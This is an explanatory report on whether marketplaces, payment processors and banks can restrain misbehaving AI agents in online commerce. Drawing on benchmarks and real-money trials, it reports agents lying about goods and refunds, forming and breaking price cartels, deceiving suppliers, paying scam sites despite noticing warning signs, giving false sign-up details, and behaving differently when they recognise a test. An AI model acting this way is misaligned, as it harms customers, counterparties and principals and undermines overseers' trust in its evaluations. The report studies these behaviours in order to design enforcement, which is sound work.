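# Online marketplaces and payment processors as enforcers against misbehaving AI agents

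## How an online purchase works, and where an AI agent enters it

Online marketplaces, card networks, payment processors and banks do much of the everyday policing of online trade. They suspend dishonest sellers, block automated visitors, decline payments that look fraudulent and take money back from merchants after customers complain. Most of this happens under private contracts, without a court or regulator, and much of it within a second or two after a customer presses the pay button.

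AI agents have begun to use these firms' services. An agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks such as browsing, negotiating, selling or paying on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. An agent may buy the wrong thing, be misled by a doctored listing or act for a principal who intends to cheat. Whether the firms that police human shoppers can also restrain agents depends first on what each firm can see and stop. Here, "platform" means any marketplace, merchant site, payment processor, card network or bank that can refuse or reverse a transaction.

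### From search to settlement

Suppose a customer buys a $120 pair of headphones from a small firm through a large marketplace. The customer searches, reads a few listings, adds the headphones to a basket and pays with a card the marketplace has on file. By then the marketplace has decided which listings to show, whether the visitor looks like a person, and whether the account, device and delivery address fit together well enough to accept the order.

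The marketplace then sends a payment message for the order to a payment processor, a firm such as Stripe or PayPal that carries messages and money between merchants, banks and card networks. The processor passes it to the acquirer, the bank that lets the merchant accept cards and is responsible for it to the card network. The network, typically Visa or Mastercard, forwards the message to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks the account, assesses the risk and sends its approval or refusal back along the same path. This step is called authorisation. If the issuer approves, it reserves $120 of the customer's balance or credit, but no money moves yet.

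Settlement follows, usually within days. Once the seller ships, the marketplace claims the money, the issuer pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer or processor credits the marketplace. The marketplace takes its commission and pays the seller, often after a waiting period. The customer may still get the money back after that, either through a refund from the seller or by disputing the payment with the issuer, which can happen weeks or months later.

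| Party | What it ordinarily sees | How it can refuse, delay or reverse the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The listing, the price and, later, the goods | Abandon the basket, cancel, return the goods, dispute the payment |
| Marketplace | Searches, clicks, device, basket, address, the records of both buyer and seller | Block the visitor, cancel the order, hold the seller's payout, refund |
| Seller | The order, the address, the customer's messages | Decline to ship, ship late, refund |
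| Processor | Amount, card, merchant, often the device, and the same card at its other merchants | Decline before the bank is involved, hold the merchant's funds, close its account |
| Acquirer | The merchant's sales, refunds and disputes over time | Demand a cash reserve, end the merchant's right to take cards |
| Card network | Payment messages from thousands of banks | Send the issuer a risk score, penalise acquirers, write the rules for reversals |
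| Issuer | The cardholder's balance and spending history, the merchant's name, the amount | Decline, ask the customer to confirm, block the card, reverse the payment |

The roles overlap in practice. Some processors are also acquirers, and American Express both runs a network and issues cards. Many marketplaces count as the merchant themselves, so the banks learn little about the small firm that sold the headphones.

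The companies along the chain also differ in what they know and what they can do. Visa analyses more than 200 billion transactions a year and 500 data elements in each, as its regional risk officer Charles Lobo wrote in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (2025). But an ordinary payment message includes the amount and the merchant's name, not the items bought. The issuer can therefore stop the $120 payment without knowing that it is for headphones. The marketplace knows what is being bought, but doesn't know whether $120 is an unusual amount for this cardholder to spend.

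### What changes when an agent does the shopping

Suppose the customer now tells an agent to find running headphones for under $120 and buy them. The later stages barely change. The same message goes through the same processor, acquirer, network and issuer, and the same money moves. At the start, however, software now produces the clicks, pauses and typing, and the company that makes and runs the agent joins the chain. Its systems hold a record of what the customer asked for, which none of the parties in the table has.

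Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, a law firm's analysis, says that the merchant and payment provider both see less of the human customer and more of an automated request. It also points to an error that the chain handles badly. An agent can present the right account and credentials, making the payment technically valid, even though the customer never intended to buy that item from that seller at that price. An agent could therefore pass every check in the table and still buy the wrong headphones.

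Card networks have started to fill the gap. According to Lobo, Visa is giving purchases initiated by agents their own transaction identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. In November 2026, OpenAI unveiled a wallet that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets, as Wahba reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026). Such schemes, and the signed records that some of them rely on, help only when the agent uses them. If an agent instead types a regular card number into a checkout form, the issuer receives it as an ordinary payment.

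### Three routes into a shop

How much a shop can tell about an agent depends heavily on how the agent gets in.

The agent may work inside the customer's browser, on the customer's machine, with the customer already logged in. The shop then sees a familiar account, a familiar device and a home internet address. Nothing obliges the agent to tell the site it is automated, and one that doesn't is an undeclared agent, whether or not it does any harm. Hogan Lovells describes the resulting behaviour as "fast but plausible" shopping. This is the hardest route for the marketplace to police, since any measure that stops the agent may also stop the customer.

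Other agents run in a remote browser on computers that belong to the agent's maker, so they can keep working after the customer puts the phone away. GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) mentions that Meta's agent, Muse, can compare items after the customer closes the app, which suggests that it works this way. A remote agent logs in with access the customer has granted, or checks out as a guest. The shop no longer sees a device it recognises, and it may see orders for many unrelated people arriving from the same few data centres. That pattern resembles an attack and is easier to notice than activity from a single customer's browser.

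The remaining route is a programming interface that the merchant opens to software. The agent sends a structured order without loading the shop's pages. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol both work this way. The merchant knows that it is dealing with an agent, usually knows whose agent it is, and can set limits or withdraw access. But the agent can buy only from stores that support its protocol.

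During the autumn of 2026, agent orders shifted sharply from protocol checkout, the channel on which merchants have the most control, to stores' own pages. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention firm's count of agent orders around Black Friday and Cyber Monday, separates agents that use the store's pages, in either kind of browser, from those that check out through a protocol. Store pages carried 15% of agent orders in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November. Much of the increase came from Muse, which Forter first detected in the week of 21 September and which placed 53% of agent orders in the week of 23 November. Grok, from xAI, placed another 19% that week, also through store pages, while ChatGPT's protocol checkout had 18%. The figures cover Forter's own clients and would miss any agent that passed for a person, so the true share on store pages is probably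 higher.

Retailers have responded to AI agents in different ways. Wahba reports that Walmart has a partnership with Google's Gemini and that Target's customers can buy its goods within ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents.

### Software on the seller's side

Sellers automated long before buyers did. Merchants with thousands of products use repricing software, which tracks competing offers and sets prices by a rule, such as undercutting the lowest competing price by a cent but never going below cost plus 5%. Other programs create listings in bulk, update stock and adjust advertising bids, commonly through programming interfaces that the marketplace provides. Marketplaces therefore have years of experience with automated sellers. They also have leverage over sellers that they lack over buyers, because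 a seller needs an account, a bank account for payouts and a good track record.

Language models let this software write product descriptions, answer questions and haggle, as well as apply pricing rules. Retailers also use them in customer service. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* describes retailers' agents that change delivery addresses and start returns, and that handled 142% more such tasks over the holidays than in the two months before. If a customer's agent complains about the headphones, a retailer's agent may well handle the complaint.

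### The instruments already in place

Platforms handle all this with four tools that predate AI agents. Seller rules are a marketplace's terms for its sellers, enforced through delisting, frozen payouts and suspension. Marketplaces wrote them to catch counterfeiters, sellers who never ship and sellers who buy fake reviews. Bot detection uses technical and behavioural signals to infer whether a visitor is automated. It was designed to catch scripts that copy prices, try stolen passwords or buy up scarce stock before people can. A fraud score is a model's estimate of the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Processors, merchants and issuers use it to approve, question or decline payments, chiefly to catch thieves using someone else's card. A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the customer disputes it with the issuer. It protects cardholders whose card a thief used or whose goods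 never arrived.

An agent shopping with its principal's permission matches none of these targets well. It is automated and is not the cardholder, but it is not a thief and it brings the merchant a sale. Lobo describes the difficulty for merchants, who protect their business by blocking malicious bots but lose a sale by blocking an authorised agent. Forter therefore advises stores to judge the identity and intent behind each order rather than block agents along with the bots. The problem is real, though Forter sells fraud-prevention services and so has a commercial interest in this advice.

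### How much agents actually buy

Reports on AI shopping mix up three quantities that differ by several orders of magnitude: visits to shops through a chatbot's link, purchases that people make after AI influences them, and orders that an agent places itself, which is the only case where an agent is at the checkout.

The large percentages mostly describe visits. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites on Cyber Monday 2026 rose 91% from the year before, and it counts that traffic by consumers' clicks on links. Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did, but people made the purchases. The base is also small, with AI assistants accounting for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic in a Bain analysis that Wahba cites.

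Some firms count visits by the agents themselves, which is more relevant but still doesn't measure sales. The security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). Agent traffic on the retail software platform commercetools quadrupled in a month (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*). The security firm HUMAN Security found that 86.6% of agent traffic in August 2025 went to product and search pages, and that checkout activity was rare.

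The largest figures for AI agents in online shopping are for purchases they influence. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* included a forecast that agents would influence one in five Cyber Week purchases. Salesforce's figure of $262 billion for the 2025 holidays also measures influence. Given what payment firms record, neither figure can be a count of orders that agents placed.

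Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe recorded over the same days of 2025. Adobe puts American online spending at the Cyber Monday evening peak at $17.5 million a minute, so the agents' orders at Stripe equal about seventy seconds of spending at that rate. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) estimates that agents placed about one in 6,150 orders, or 0.016%. The two estimates are compatible, since agents place larger orders than people do, averaging $218 against $98 in Forter's data.

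Growth from this tiny base has been fast. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agent spending through Stripe over the Black Friday and Cyber Monday weekend reached 115 times its 1 September level, an annual rate of more than $1 billion, and that 41% of the weekend's users were new to it. As recently as April, American Express executive Luke Gebb said in an interview for Kubinec's *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agentic commerce as transactions.

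Poor reliability and low trust both limit purchases by AI agents. Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Wahba, who describes the test, also reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

All the purchase figures are probably too low, because an undeclared agent in a customer's own browser is counted as a person. Nobody has a good estimate of how many undeclared agents there are. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing group Accenture Song, puts agents at under 1% of American Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases and thinks their share could reach 10% next year. Reaching 10% from Stripe's 0.05% would take a two-hundredfold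 rise. Forter's count of agent orders grew 197-fold in the past year, but it started from almost nothing, before Muse existed.

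## What counts as misbehaviour by an AI agent in a market

An agent that overpays and an agent that lies to a seller may both be called "misbehaving", but they harm different people and call for different remedies. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, uses the word broadly. For its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users, it looked for any case of an agent acting "in an unintended or undesirable way". That definition suits a tester who can read everything the agent wrote, but a bank needs a narrower one because it has only a second to approve or refuse a payment.

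On a narrower definition, an agent misbehaves when it breaches an obligation to someone in the market, its principal did not order the breach, and it had the information to avoid the breach. The agent's motive and the model's internal workings don't matter, so an agent "lies" in this sense if it states something false while the truth is available to it.

### Whom the agent wrongs

An agent wrongs its principal by exceeding its instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) applies long-standing legal concepts about human agents to software. An agent's actual authority covers what the principal spelled out, plus whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. Suppose a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100. An agent who picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service probably stays within that authority. A human agent who spent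 $150 would exceed it and owe the $50 difference, but software has no money of its own, so someone else has to bear the loss.

Disloyalty is harder to spot. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, the user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys it at $450 because its maker has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, the goods arrive, and the payment would not look odd to the issuer.

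An agent that lies about an item's condition, or promises a refund and never pays it, harms its counterparty, the buyer or seller on the other side of the deal. Price-fixing harms the market more widely. If competing sellers' agents agree on a minimum price, every sale may be honest in itself, and customers have little reason to complain because they never see the price that competition would have produced. Matching a rival's public price is ordinary business, so marketplaces that act against sellers with similar prices have to distinguish it from price-fixing.

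Finally, an agent can wrong the platform by breaking its access rules, for instance by opening an account with false details or entering a shop that bars automated visitors, though this may harm nobody else. Amazon blocks outside agents while Target sells through ChatGPT, so an honest purchase by an agent can break the rules at Amazon but be allowed at Target.

### Crimes, mistakes and deceived agents

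When a thief tells an agent to shop with a stolen card, the agent follows its instructions and the thief commits a crime. Riedl and Desai call this the "bad tool problem", and they use "errant tool problem" for an agent that goes beyond what its user wanted. An enforcer can deal with the first problem by closing the thief's account, but an errant agent will repeat its error for other customers until its maker corrects it.

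Honest mistakes are harder to separate from misbehaviour. An agent that orders the wrong shoes because the listing gave the wrong size had no way to know, whereas an agent that ignored a correct listing did. Andon Labs, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it can draw on at that moment) or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The same test works for purchases, but applying it requires the agent's records, which its maker holds and the platforms don't, so an issuer can't tell a mistaken $150 payment from a reckless one.

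An agent may also pay a fraudster who deceived it. The fraudster is then the wrongdoer, and the agent and its principal are victims. But the deception doesn't excuse the agent if the warning signs were on the page and it paid anyway.

### Five test cases

Five cases, most of them variations on buying $120 headphones, show where the definition works and where it fails. They also require different capabilities from the platforms' tools.

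| Case | What happens | Whom it may wrong | Is it misbehaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overspender | The customer allows $120. The agent, with valid access to the card, pays $150 | The principal | Yes, if the limit was clear |
| The undeclared shopper | The agent buys the right headphones at the right price without telling the shop it is automated | At most the platform | Only if the shop's rules forbid it |
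| The sham shop | The agent pays a fake store, and nothing arrives | The principal | Only if the agent had seen signs of fraud |
| The dishonest seller | A seller's agent lies about refunds, or agrees prices with rivals | Buyers, or the market | Yes, unless the seller ordered it, which makes it the seller's own wrong |
| The ownerless agent | An agent opens accounts and trades, and nobody can tell whom it acts for | The platform and anyone the agent owes money | It depends on what the agent does |

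A shop that screens only for automation will turn away the undeclared shopper, which hides that it is an AI agent but follows the customer's instructions exactly. The shop may also accept a purchase the customer never wanted from an overspender that identifies itself correctly and that the shop recognises.

An ownerless agent raises what Riedl and Desai call the disclosure problem. Agency law helps the other party to a deal find out who the principal is, so that it can decide whether to do business and knows whom to pursue if something goes wrong. If no principal can be identified, a platform can still close the account or keep the balance, but there is nobody to pay a debt or be deterred from future misbehaviour. Such an agent could also hire people for tasks that require a body or a legal name.

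### Agents trading second-hand goods

Second-hand trade leaves plenty of room for misbehaviour because buyers rely on strangers' descriptions of goods they can't yet examine. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated such a marketplace three times, each time with 100 agents on a single model for 30 simulated days. Each agent had an inventory from a public eBay sample, something to buy, a maximum price for purchases and a minimum price for sales. The researchers instructed the agents to list only what they owned, describe its condition truthfully and keep personal information private. They could check claims against the simulator's record of who held what, and a language model judged the messages.

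The benchmark counts six kinds of safety failure:

- overstating an item's condition;
- listing an item the seller does not hold;
- promising one item to several buyers;
- confirming a deal before delivery or inspection;
- revealing personal details or moving the deal off the platform;
- claiming a reputation that the platform's records don't support.

Most of these acts harm the counterparty, but a buyer's agent that confirms too early, or an agent that leaks personal details, mainly hurts its own principal. The list doesn't include price-fixing.

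Between 32% and 54% of agreed deals went through with at least one failure, depending on the model. Double promises were especially persistent. Of the 353 that reached another trader, 350 were not stopped. Many look more like poor bookkeeping than planning. In the GPT-5.5 market, agents attempted 150 double promises but considered making one only 84 times in their recorded reasoning. These still count as misbehaviour under the narrow definition because the agents could see their own offers and scheduled exchanges.

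Wang and colleagues then copied each market as it stood on day 30, used one of five models to control 20 of the agents, and ran the market for another week. With ordinary instructions, these agents attempted 71 double promises across all runs. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, the total rose to 107, with an increase for every model, although the new instructions included no request to break rules.

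In a further set of runs, the 20 agents had instructions to take money from other traders, for example by listing goods they didn't own. These runs test whether an agent obeys a dishonest principal, not whether it misbehaves without being told to. Of the tested sellers' completed deals, 33.4% involved an unavailable or overstated item, compared with 15.4% under ordinary instructions. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%.

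The most worrying result for a marketplace is that it would see little of this in its own records. The simulated platform listed 86% of deals as completed under honest instructions and 83% under dishonest ones, while average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33. Wang and colleagues also recalculated the outcomes on the assumption that any buyer who inspected a faulty or missing item would refuse it. Earnings were then nearly equal, at $17.65 under honest instructions and $18.18 under dishonest ones. A check at handover could therefore remove most of the profit from cheating, but only if inspections are as reliable as the calculation assumes, and a buyer can't inspect a parcel before the seller ships it.

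### Agents in front of a sham shop

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites for *ScamWorld*, using reports from victims, watchdogs and authorities. They gave agents ordinary errands on these sites, such as booking a rental, and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, usually a payment. Across 2,262 trials, the deception rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The same agents completed nearly all the tasks on 53 legitimate sites, so those deceived less often weren't simply refusing to buy.

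In 220 of the 492 failures, the agent had noted a specific risk before it took the final step, so "deceived" is too lenient a description of many of these agents. One agent questioned a $150 deposit that it was to send to a private owner through Zelle, an American bank-transfer service. According to the site, the deposit would not count towards the rental, but the agent paid anyway. When Wu and colleagues asked the agents directly whether the sites were scams, the agents identified 97% of the scams.

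Most of the deceived agents that voiced a concern said they continued because of the user's request. Wu and colleagues warn that this may not be the real cause. It is also a poor claim to authority, because a request to book a rental doesn't imply permission to accept whatever terms the site adds. In many sham-shop cases, the agent is therefore closer to the overspender than to an innocent victim.

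Agents went ahead with 28% of scams that involved a payment but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The payment scams are a problem for banks because fraud checks are designed mainly to catch thieves using someone else's card, and in these scams the customer's own agent sends the money.

The agent's maker may have an easier remedy. In tests on three of the models, a one-sentence warning that some sites may be scams lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points and the completion rate on legitimate sites by 3.

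The rates apply only once an agent has reached a scam. If one purchase in a thousand led to a sham shop, a deception rate of 11% to 35% would mean roughly one to four bad payments per 10,000 purchases. Real scams may also be harder to recognise, because Wu and colleagues made sure that a warning sign appeared before the final step and had to add one themselves to about half the sites. But several of the models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are their makers' lighter versions, and stronger models may do better. The study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would have lost more or less money.

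### Refunds and price agreements in Vending-Bench

Evidence on dishonest sellers comes largely from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and handles complaints. In the Arena, a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

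An Arena run from July 2026 produced a price agreement within days. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, recounts how GPT-5.6 Sol, whose drinks cost it $1.50 a bottle, persuaded its rivals to charge no less than $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulation's "management" and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management answered every message by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did. If it had punished Opus, it would have been enforcing the cartel. The agreement itself wronged the customers, and Sol and Opus also wronged their fellow conspirators by breaking it. Opus finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*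 (2026).

Some agents were also dishonest about refunds. Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In September's tests, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 still refused refunds and that Grok 4.7 refused most.

All three models in the September tests also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

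Price-fixing changed sharply from one model version to the next:

- In May 2026, Andon Labs, in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models did, and detected no deception.
- Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, as the company found in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.
- Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.
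- Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part.

The set-ups differ, so the figures don't form a clean trend, but they suggest that a platform can't rely for long on what it knows about a model's family or maker. A model can also score well without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra topped September's ranking with $15,515 and never lied.

The Arena also encourages ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a web summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, describes instructions that threaten the less profitable agents with shutdown. A merchant who wants repeat customers probably wouldn't give its agent such instructions.

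### From simulated markets to real ones

Agents increasingly notice that a market is a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled the paper behind it. The model took customer complaints for exam questions, suspected that its trading partners were fake and placed only small orders. It came twelfth, with $9,628. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested influenced a real choice by a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, up from 32% for Opus 5. It also argues that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes behaviour. An agent may therefore behave better or worse in a simulation than it would with real customers.

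The simulations also lack most of the penalties that real traders face. BazaarBench doesn't follow disputes after delivery, and the Arena's management never acts. Neither can show whether an agent would behave better if it risked losing its account or payout.

Experiments with real money have revealed different faults. Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked with Andon Labs to move the vending test from simulation to a small shop in its own office, which Anthropic describes as a preliminary test of whether AI can manage economic resources. The agent, Claudius, offered discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many items. This harmed its principal, whereas the Arena's agents had cheated customers for profit. Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour, as chief executive to supervise it. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour evidently shared Claudius's weakness,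 since it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds.

*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, a PYMNTS article, attributes the drop in performance from simulations to the real world to unpredictable human behaviour. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that the real world is much more complex. Real customers look for whatever concessions they can get from the agent, instead of following a script or a model's usual patterns as simulated customers do.

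In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the newest real-money trial, Andon Labs let three models use real platforms to start five online businesses each, from a same-day funeral programme service to a Santa booking site. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and payments through Stripe. All fifteen lost money. Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it didn't yet have, much as BazaarBench's sellers did, and twice gave false birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date, and GPT-6.2 Astra would not even accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf.

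The invented birth dates make the case of an agent with no owner less hypothetical. Andon Labs was behind these businesses and could have taken responsibility for them, but the forms recorded the details of a person who did not exist. The fifteen businesses made a total of only 12 sales, far too few to estimate how often agents cheat real customers.

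## The argument for making platforms the enforcers

A marketplace or bank can refuse to deal with an AI agent that overspends or lies about refunds, even though it can't retrain the agent's model. An agent that can't hold an account, make payments or receive payouts can do little more harm there. Legal scholars call a firm with this power a gatekeeper, meaning a third party that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. One example is an accountant who refuses to sign false financial statements.

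### What a gatekeeper does

If an agent tries to spend $150 on headphones when its customer allowed $120, a card issuer acting as gatekeeper can decline the payment. A regulator makes a public rule about spending limits and fines the agent's maker for breaking it, using powers that a legislature grants and courts can review. If the payment goes through, a court hears both sides afterward and may order the maker to repay the extra $30. An insurer pays the customer the $30 and raises the maker's premium. The gatekeeper can act before any money moves, and it usually does so without hearing from the customer or the maker.

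Real platforms mix these roles. A card network acts much like a regulator when it fines acquirers, and an issuer acts partly as a court when it rules on a disputed payment.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold third parties liable for misconduct that they don't commit or chiefly profit from but could prevent. In plain words, the answer has four conditions:

- the misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoers themselves don't deter enough of it;
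- gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to stop it;
- gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business;
- legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

AI agents only partly meet these conditions. An agent has no money to pay a fine and its maker may be hard to find, though ordinary law can reach a company as large as Meta. Platforms already have a strong motive to stop purchases with stolen cards, because those purchases cost them money, and a weaker motive to stop sellers' agents from fixing prices. Reliability is the hardest condition to meet, because a customer can send a rejected agent to another shop. Gilson (1990) raised a similar doubt about lawyers as gatekeepers, asking whether they would want the role and whether their clients would let them play it.

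### Five premises

The case for platforms as the first line of enforcement rests on five premises. These premises break Kraakman's requirement that prevention be reliable and affordable into testable claims.

| Premise | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| 1. Harmful agents must pass through a platform | Much of the harmful trade runs through channels where nobody can refuse it |
| 2. The platform can recognise an agent and learn whose it is | Undeclared agents routinely pass for people, or the trail ends at an invented name |
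| 3. The platform can tell misbehaviour from ordinary trade | Good and bad deals look the same in the records that the platform holds |
| 4. The platform can impose a cost on someone able to prevent a repeat | The penalties fall on customers or throwaway accounts, and the same agents repeat the same faults |
| 5. The platform will enforce when it should and hold back when it should not | Platforms tolerate profitable misconduct, or refuse lawful trade and leave their errors uncorrected |

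A platform can restrain a harmful agent only if premises 1 to 4 all hold for the same transaction. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, platforms would restrain only about 41% of harmful agents (0.8⁴). That might still be worthwhile as a first line of enforcement, but it would leave most harmful agents to courts, regulators and the agents' makers.

Success on one premise also does not make up for failure on another. BazaarBench's simulated marketplace could identify every agent, but its records contained little evidence of the cheating. Premise 5 also concerns honest agents. A platform can catch every dishonest agent and still harm honest ones by turning them away.

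### What happened when banks refused spam shops

The best evidence that refusing payment works comes from the fight against email spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months of 2010 and bought goods from the shops behind them, which sold medicines, imitation watches and pirated software. They obtained payment records for 76 purchases and found that only 13 banks had processed the payments for the shops. After weighting the shops by spam volume, they found that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payment for more than 95% of the goods.

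Other parts of the business depended on a few suppliers too. One Russian company that registers web addresses had handled almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer could replace a domain for less than $1, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks of checks. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find even a middleman who would provide one in under five days. They therefore proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. With a few test purchases, the list could be updated faster than a shop could find another bank.

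Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Owners of drug and software brands soon tried cutting off payments to online shops. They made test purchases and reported the shops to the card networks, which identified each shop's acquirer and told it to act or face fines.

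In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues spent two years following 40 sales networks, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 went through, and recorded which merchant account took each payment. When an account dropped out of use, they checked what happened to the network's next order.

| Next order after an account dropped out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
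|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from their banks. But the share of sellers with no further successful order was almost the same with or without a complaint, so the overall figures don't show that complaints put sellers out of business.

The results differed by product. Among software sellers, 6 of 16 accounts were not replaced after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 accounts that had no complaint. Among pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 with a complaint and 26 of 141 without. These numbers are small, but the software sellers' messages to each other also suggest that the complaints were working. One software network announced that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting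 on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. McCoy and colleagues attribute this success to persistence. A large software company had pursued every network and each new account it opened, so banks had no reason to take such clients.

Complaints against the pharmacies were less consistent, and more of the pharmacies survived, though at a cost. Banks that take risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. Some sellers adapted by demanding photo identification to keep out test buyers, and an advertiser for one such pharmacy reported that only about 10% of orders were completed. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with a false category rose from about one in ten in 2010 to about seven in ten by the end of the study.

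Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that payment intervention could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee. Refusing payments therefore worked against more than one illicit trade, but the software case suggests that it closes a trade only under sustained pressure.

### Why spam shops were easier to stop

A single test order, often for a few tens of dollars, could show that a spam shop sold counterfeit goods and identify the account that took the money. The shop would sell the same goods to the next customer. One test would reveal less about an AI agent, which may overspend on one purchase and buy correctly on the next. Its maker may also have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

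Closing a spam shop's account also inconvenienced few honest people, whereas most orders placed by agents are legitimate. ScamWorld estimates that one to four of every 10,000 agent purchases go to a sham shop. At that rate, a filter that blocked all of those purchases but wrongly refused 1% of honest ones would refuse 25 to 100 honest orders for every bad one it blocked.

Shops that advertised through spam needed merchant accounts to receive payment, and a merchant account is slow to replace. A shopping agent pays with its customer's card. If the issuer blocks that card, the customer suffers, and the agent can carry on with another one. The spam evidence therefore applies better to agents that sell dishonestly, which also have to receive payments, than to shopping agents that overspend.

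The bottleneck for shopping agents is their makers. Muse, Grok and ChatGPT placed 90% of the agent orders that Forter counted in the week of 23 November, a concentration close to that of the three spam banks. Shops and card networks could threaten to cut off a maker's access, and a maker, unlike an issuer, can fix a fault for all its customers at once. This is the most promising way to satisfy premise 4. However, a ban on Muse would also stop all its legitimate orders, and the approach wouldn't work against someone who runs an open model on a home computer.

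Lastly, brand owners were losing sales to spam shops, so they paid for the test purchases and kept complaining. A customer who loses $30 to an overspending agent has much less reason to investigate.

### Building the missing parts

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes technical systems and shared protocols that platforms lack. These would operate outside the agents and shape how they deal with the world. The paper compares training an agent to behave well to teaching people to drive, and the infrastructure to traffic lights and number plates.

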